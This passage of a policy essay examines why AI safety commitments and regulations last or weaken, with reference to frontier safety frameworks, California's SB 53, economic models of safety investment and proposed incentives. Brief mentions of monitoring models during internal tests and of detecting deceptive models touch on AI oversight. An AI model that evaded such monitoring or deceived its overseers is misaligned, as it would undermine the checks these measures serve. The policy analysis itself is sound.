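The first three examples fit the argument well, but the last two don't, because both commitments demanded little of developers. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits into a separate document and described them less specifically, even though audits help protect its own property. Zhu chose the examples mainly to illustrate how developers disclose changes, so they are not a fair sample of the commitments that weakened.

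A commitment can also last because it is too vague to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, and often left unclear who would decide. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

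These scores measure what companies promised in writing, while the earlier White House scores measured what they had disclosed about their conduct. A developer with low scores could still be careful in practice. But if a framework requires only "appropriate" safeguards, almost anything the developer does could satisfy it, and the wording could stay the same for years while the safeguards became weaker. A study that counted surviving commitments would then make the vaguest ones look the most durable.

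Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Each of those practices was therefore acceptable to at least one developer. But a single developer might be unable to sustain all of them at once, and developers might drop any of them if competition became closer.

### Imposed AI rules that governments ended or delayed

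In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, the security of their weights and the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months later. The reports cost little by these companies' standards, so the cost to developers is unlikely to be why he revoked the order. Trump had promised to revoke it, and a president can revoke an executive order by signing another.

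After the order ended, developers continued to test their models and publish safety frameworks, practices the order had covered, but the government lost its right to the reports. This fits the durability argument, because the practices that developers had their own reasons to continue outlasted the one that mainly served the government. However, the order's short life shows more about how easily presidents can undo executive orders than about imposed rules in general.

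The European Union has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by a year or more, but its rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

This pattern also seems to favour rules that developers can accept, since most leading developers had signed the code of practice for general-purpose models. But the postponed rules cover far more companies, and the technical standards those companies needed were late. The EU might have postponed the rules for that reason even if the industry had liked them.

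California wants to strengthen SB 53, and the main threat to the act comes from federal bills that would override it. But the act could also remain in force while developers weaken the frameworks it relies on, because it lets them change their own frameworks as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Zhu compared revisions before and after the act took effect. Weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before January 2026 and 72% afterwards. The share of all changes that developers did not properly disclose rose from 60% to 67%. There were too few revisions to tell whether the law caused either difference, but the law did not stop developers from weakening their commitments or describing the changes vaguely. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every important change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment.

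Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties under laws such as SB 53, and revised it three times between March and July 2026. By the time Zhu collected the documents, the three earlier versions were no longer on the website that had hosted them. Readers could see Anthropic's summary of the changes but could not check it against the old text. A legal duty to publish a framework therefore does little to protect any particular promise in it.

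### Rules that won over their opponents

An imposed rule can also last because companies adapt to it. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that a reform, once passed, tends to survive if it breaks up the groups that benefited from the old system and leads others to invest in the new one. After the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, carriers reorganised their routes and new competitors entered, so the old system had few defenders left. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks but created no comparable group to defend the change, and Congress gradually added new breaks.

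American limits on mercury pollution show how opponents of a rule can become its defenders. In 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency set limits on mercury and other toxic pollution from coal and oil power plants. The agency estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year, and power companies were among those that sued. In June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency should have considered the cost before deciding to regulate. But the first compliance deadline had passed two months earlier, and most companies had already installed equipment or closed plants. The limits stayed in force while the agency corrected its mistake.

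In 2018, while the Trump administration was reconsidering the legal basis for the limits, the main associations of power companies asked the EPA to keep the limits in place. They wrote that their members had spent more than $18 billion on compliance and had cut mercury emissions by nearly 90%. Many of these companies recover such spending through electricity prices that state regulators approve, and repeal could have led regulators to question the charges. In 2020 the EPA withdrew its finding that the regulation was justified but kept the limits.

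The power companies were defending limits they already met, which is different from wanting stricter ones. Some coal producers still wanted the limits gone, because they had lost customers and had no investment in the new equipment. Cheap natural gas also helped by giving power companies another reason to close old coal plants. Still, the companies' change of position is hard to explain without the money they had already spent.

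This suggests that an AI rule will gain more defenders if most of its cost comes at the start. A developer that had already rebuilt its data centres to resist state-backed thieves would save little from repeal, and might want its rivals to bear the same expense. By contrast, a developer pays continuously for the computing power used in monitoring, and would save that money as soon as it stopped. Delaying a release involves no investment in equipment either, and the developer loses sales with each new delay.

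Biden's executive order mostly required developers to report information and was in force only briefly, so they invested little in complying with it and had little reason to defend it. Postponing a law can have the same effect, because companies put off the spending that might have led them to support it. Companies that prepared early may regret having done so.

Cases like the mercury limits complicate the argument that rules last longer when they suit the companies they bind. The limits were against the companies' interests at first, but the companies later had a financial reason to keep them, as happened with DuPont and the ozone treaty. The limits came to suit the companies partly because they had lasted long enough for the companies to adapt. A researcher who looked only at the end would miss this and conclude that the limits had lasted because they suited the companies.

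### Why these cases can't settle the question

A few examples can look convincing by chance. Suppose a researcher finds that one of four interest-backed rules has ended, compared with three of four other rules. If the kind of rule made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur by chance 24% of the time.

Detecting a realistic difference would take many more cases. Suppose rules that suit developers have a 10% chance of ending each year and other rules have a 20% chance. After three years, 73% of the first group and 51% of the second would still be in force. A study would need about 75 rules of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. There are far fewer separate AI safety rules than that, most are less than three years old, and nobody yet knows how long those still in force will last.

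The rules also differ in too many other ways for a simple comparison. An executive order is easier to undo than a statute, and a company can rewrite its own policy without asking legislators. If executive orders go against developers' interests more often than company policies do, a simple comparison would mistake the effect of the type of rule for the effect of those interests. The Hollywood contract avoids some of these problems because all its terms had the same parties and the same expiry date. But its terms survived the 2026 renewal whether or not they protected the studios' copyrights, so it shows no difference in how long the two kinds of terms last.

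Zhu's data could support a better test. Raters who did not know what had happened to each commitment could estimate how much it would cost the developer and how much it would earn. A researcher could then check whether unprofitable commitments were weakened more often than profitable ones within the same revision. Comparing commitments within one revision would hold the company, the date and the political climate constant.

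The test's more than 500 cases would still not all be independent. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments at once, many for the same reason. The ratings would also be guesses about costs that only the developer knows. The test would cover only written promises, so it would miss safeguards that a developer kept after deleting the promise, as well as those it abandoned while the promise stayed in place.

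## Whether rules that developers want to keep reduce risk

Companies can obey a rule for decades without making anyone safer, because they may have been doing what it requires all along.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, raised this objection about treaties. Other scholars had noticed that governments usually keep their international agreements even when nobody punishes those that don't, and had concluded that punishment hardly matters. Downs and colleagues answered with a story in which a school board member wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done any harm. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and in a district that made no cuts. Orchestras in both districts make very few. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may have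 switched to easier pieces.

Governments choose which treaties to join, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. High compliance could therefore mean that governments keep difficult promises without enforcement, or that they make only easy ones. To tell which, Downs and colleagues look at a treaty's depth, which is how much it requires governments to change what they would have done without it.

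### Evidence from arms control and trade

Deeper agreements need stronger penalties, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In one example, two countries each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, either can deter cheating by threatening to suspend the deal for two periods. They can sustain a cut of at most about 37%, and only if cheating would end the deal forever.

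Early nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union were shallow. The first, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. The second, in 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%, close to what both sides had planned. A later treaty, START, cut warheads by about 40% and had no provision for enforcement, so it looks like a counterexample to the claim that deep treaties need enforcement. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count it because the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its arsenal anyway. That is reasonable, but their argument is hard to refute if they count every shallow treaty as support and explain away the deep ones.

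The evidence on trade is stronger. Under GATT, the earlier world trade agreement, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. In the 1990s governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers. At the same time, they strengthened enforcement by creating the World Trade Organization, where a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it.

For more than 20 years, oil tankers dumped far more oil at sea than international limits allowed. In 1978 governments changed their approach and required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet almost every owner complied. Ports could detain a ship that lacked them, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Inspectors can also check a tank in port much more easily than they can catch a ship dumping oil at sea.

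### Can a modest agreement become stricter?

A shallow agreement may be worth having if it leads to a deeper one. Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation can start with easy promises, and that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more to promote it than enforcement has. But they doubt that cooperation can go much further without penalties.

They class the ozone treaty as shallow because most of the early cuts came before countries had ratified it. Its members later made it much stricter, which supports the case for starting small. But its trade bans also fit the view that deep cooperation needs enforcement.

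California is proposing to add tougher duties and powers to SB 53. Developers, by contrast, can rewrite their own safety frameworks without penalty, and these frameworks have weakened more often than they have strengthened. Downs and colleagues would expect both developments, although California has not yet adopted its additions.

### Which AI safety measures would change the most

A high score for keeping a commitment can be misleading. Wang and colleagues gave AI companies an average of 92% for their 2023 promise to the White House to mark AI-generated pictures and sound. But half of the 16 companies made no models that generate pictures or sound, so they got full marks largely by default. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether it changed what they did.

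California's SB 53 raises the same doubt. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that much of the law codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. Lawfare agrees that a few developers were already doing what the law requires, but notes that it also forces disclosure from those that were not, such as xAI. The law can therefore require much more change from some developers than from others. Developers have less to gain from its rules on incident reports and whistleblowers, which can expose problems they would prefer to keep private.

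The table rates each measure by how much a developer gains from it and how much a binding rule would probably change the developer's conduct. The ratings are rough judgements, since nobody has measured most of these effects.

| Measure | Developer's own interest | Likely additional effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting what a model can do | Strong | Small | It helps to sell the model, and all 16 White House signatories did it |
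| Stopping rivals from copying a model | Strong | Small | Developers already try to |
| Protecting model weights from ordinary thieves | Strong | Small to moderate | Theft hurts the developer, but even leading companies had gaps |
| Publishing a safety framework | Moderate | Small for most leaders, larger for others | Most frontier developers already had one |
| Monitoring models during internal tests | Moderate | Moderate | OpenAI did not monitor every test before the Hugging Face break-in |
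| Reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers | Weak | Moderate | Outsiders learn what a company might hide |
| Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves | Weak to moderate | Large | The cost is very high and much of the harm falls on others |
| Sharing safety research with rivals | Weak | Moderate to large | It could make every company safer, but helps competitors |
| Limiting internal use of untested models | Weak | Large | It slows the developer's own research |
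| Delaying a release | Weak | Large | The developer loses sales |

Delaying a release, limiting internal use of untested models and sharing safety research could all reduce risk substantially, but a developer gains little from doing them if its competitors do not. Internal use is easy to overlook, but a developer can use a new model for its own coding and research long before any customer sees it, and a rule about releases would not prevent an accident in that period.

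A company that shared a better way to detect deceptive models would reduce the risk at every company, but it would also help its rivals sell agents that customers trust. Nine of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments could show that they shared safety information with other companies, and only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared it with the government. These figures don't measure whether any of the information was valuable.

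The pattern in the table is partly true by definition, because a developer that profits from a precaution has usually taken it already. A rule that suits developers can do the most good when they haven't yet taken the precaution. Before July 2026, OpenAI had sound commercial reasons to monitor all of its tests, and a rule might have made it act on them sooner. But a rule that greatly changes conduct doesn't necessarily reduce risk. For example, a delay achieves little if the developer doesn't use the time to find and fix problems.

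### How a weak minimum can lower safety

It seems that a law requiring less than companies already do could at worst be useless. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that it can do harm if it applies to only one of the companies that build a product. Their model has a general developer and a specialist, such as a firm that adapts AI for hospitals:

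1. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer decides how much to invest in the model's safety and performance.
3. The specialist decides how much to add.
4. They sell the product and split the revenue in fixed shares.

In their main example, put in dollars, each point of safety adds $1 million to revenue, which the two companies split equally. Adding *n* points costs a company $10,000 × *n*². With no law, each adds 25 points, because another point would cost it more than the $500,000 it would get back. The product scores 50. The developer receives $25 million from the added safety and spends $6.25 million, so its profit is $18.75 million.

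Now the regulator requires the specialist to bring the product up to at least 40 points. The developer can stop investing in safety because the specialist has to make up the difference. The developer then receives $20 million and spends nothing, so it is better off, but the product's score falls from 50 to 40.

Any minimum between 37.5 and 50 points has this effect. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved. A higher minimum raises safety, unless it is so strict that one of the companies gives up on the product.

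Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful minimum exists whenever costs follow this general pattern and both companies would invest in both safety and performance without a law. That condition holds as long as safety work doesn't raise the cost of performance work too much. A minimum that applies only to the general developer doesn't cause this problem, so the model is no reason to worry about SB 53. It is more relevant to a law that regulates hospitals' use of AI but not the companies that train the models.

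A law that sets a minimum for both companies can help everyone. If each has to add 30 points, the product scores 60 and each company makes $21 million, so both would welcome the law. It would still need a penalty, because once the developer had added its 30 points, the specialist could make another $250,000 by adding only 25.

The model assumes perfect enforcement, treats safety as a single number and counts only the safety that customers pay for. In Tsoy's model of the same kind of supply chain, a legal minimum never lowers total safety, so the result depends on the assumptions. Legislators should at least check what the other companies in the chain will do.

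### Voluntary action that heads off a law

A company can also do harm by being just safe enough to discourage legislators. People who want a law must spend time and money campaigning for it, and companies can prevent the campaign by voluntarily doing enough that it no longer seems worth the effort (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000, *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*).

If a law would be worth $100 million to the public but would take a $30 million campaign to pass, campaigning would leave the public $70 million better off. Companies can prevent the campaign, and avoid a more expensive law, by making voluntary improvements worth slightly more than $70 million to the public. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which such self-regulation leaves everyone better off, counting the cost of influencing policy.

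But if the campaign would cost $90 million, improvements worth just over $10 million are enough to prevent it. The public is still no worse off than if it had campaigned, but it has far less protection than the law would have given. The reasoning also assumes that people know what the companies are doing and that the companies will keep doing it. If the companies drop their improvements after people have given up on the campaign, the public ends up with neither the law nor the improvements. This is a serious danger in AI because developers have often weakened their own frameworks.

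Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on toxic chemical releases in the United States. They treated growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that companies cut releases in response to that growth. Growing membership might also mean that customers and employees cared more about pollution, so the threat of regulation may not fully explain the cuts.

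Voluntary agreements don't always prevent stricter laws. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) considers programmes in which a government offers companies some help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. Governments may use these weak tools because political opposition has already made a tax impossible. The White House commitments could be an example. Companies said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, so the commitments were, at least officially, a stopgap. It is hard to know whether Congress would have acted without them.

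### Voluntary promises with penalties

A voluntary promise may achieve more if breaking it has consequences. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, study this in a model of two developers racing for a large prize. Each can work safely or cut corners. Cutting corners is cheaper and, in their main example, 1.5 times as fast, but it may cause a disaster that costs the developer everything it has won. What the developers should do depends on how likely that is:

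| Chance of disaster from cutting corners | Best for the developers as a group | What developers tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cut corners | Cut corners |
| 33% to 78% | Work safely | Cut corners |
| Above 78% | Work safely | Work safely |

Only the middle range needs a remedy. In Han and colleagues' model, the two developers can promise each other before the race that they will work safely. If both promise and one cheats, either the other developer or an outside institution slows the cheater down. A developer that never promised faces no penalty. The simulation runs many races, and developers tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

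Across much of the middle range of risk, the winning strategy is to promise to work safely, punish developers who break the promise, and work unsafely against those who refuse to make it. Refusing therefore brings no advantage, and safe work spreads. When the risk is low, developers decline to promise and work unsafely. Han and colleagues prefer this system to punishing all unsafe work, which would slow innovation where the risk is worth taking. The penalty has to be efficient, because if punishing a cheat slows the punisher just as much, some developers make the promise and break it. The Seoul commitments have no formal penalty for developers who break them.

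In the model, whether a gamble is worthwhile depends on the developers' prize and losses but not on harm to anyone else, so a 30% chance of disaster can look acceptable. If a disaster could also kill people outside the industry, safe work would be best for society even at a much lower chance of one. The winning strategy is also risky in a real race. Developers in the model meet repeatedly and learn from one another, but there may be only one race to the most powerful AI, and a single refusal could lead everyone to cut corners in it.

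### Paying for safety that developers would not choose

Governments can also try to make safety profitable where it isn't already, for example by designing a licence that only a developer with a safe model would want. Suppose that entering the market costs $10 million, and that a licence brings in $30 million if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails. A developer whose safe model has a 90% chance of passing can expect $27 million in revenue on average, so it enters. A developer whose unsafe model has a 20% chance can expect only $6 million, which is less than the cost of entering, so it stays out.

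Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that such licences can separate good models from bad ones perfectly only if every random mixture of failing models also fails. Ordinary checklists often break this condition. If a model must score above 70% on each of two tests, a model that scores 90% and 60% fails, and so does one that scores 60% and 90%. A developer that switched between the two models at random would average 75% on each test and pass.

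Other proposals use public money. Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that rewards are more realistic than mandates in the current American political climate, and suggests a tax credit for safety research. The precedent is a 1983 law that gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases and led to hundreds of new treatments. Drug companies already had money, as AI developers do, but the credit changed how they spent it. Arbel notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and then gave it 1% to 2%.

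Arbel gives no total cost, but the cost depends heavily on whether the credit covers all of a developer's safety research or only the increase. A developer might spend $500 million a year on safety research without a credit and $600 million with a 20% credit. A credit on all of that spending would cost taxpayers $120 million, which is more than the $100 million of added research, while a credit on only the increase would cost $20 million.

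The main objection is that developers could relabel ordinary research as safety research. Arbel proposes audits and thinks it would be irrational for a company to risk its reputation by diverting a modest subsidy into making models more capable. But a company can instead claim the credit for work it would have done anyway, such as making a model more reliable for customers, and much of that work does involve safety.

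Arbel also suggests a credit of perhaps 10% for customers who buy certified AI services. This would reach foreign developers that sell in the United States, just as American energy-efficiency credits led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products. The AI credit could be very expensive. If customers spent $100 billion a year on certified services, it would cost $10 billion. If it led developers to do an extra $1 billion of safety work, taxpayers would pay $10 for each extra dollar of that work.

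Arbel would encourage developers to share research by letting them patent safety methods but requiring them to license the patents to rivals at modest royalties. Rivals would bear most of the cost. Arbel takes Volvo as the model, which in 1959 let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt and became famous for safety. But unlike a seat belt, which protects the person who buys the car, many AI safeguards protect strangers.

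Evidence that recognition works also needs checking to see whether the recognition caused the improvement. Arbel cites a US government programme that honours workplaces with good safety records. Its members have injury rates about 50% below the industry average, but since workplaces need a good record to join, much of that gap probably existed beforehand.

The last proposal is to give safer developers priority in government contracts, along with faster security clearances and access to government data. This could be cheap: if agencies spent $5 billion a year on AI and paid 4% more for qualifying products, the premium would cost $200 million a year. But the reward would have to match the profit a developer gave up. If a delay cost a developer $2 billion in profit, it would need $10 billion in extra government contracts at a 20% profit margin to make up the loss.
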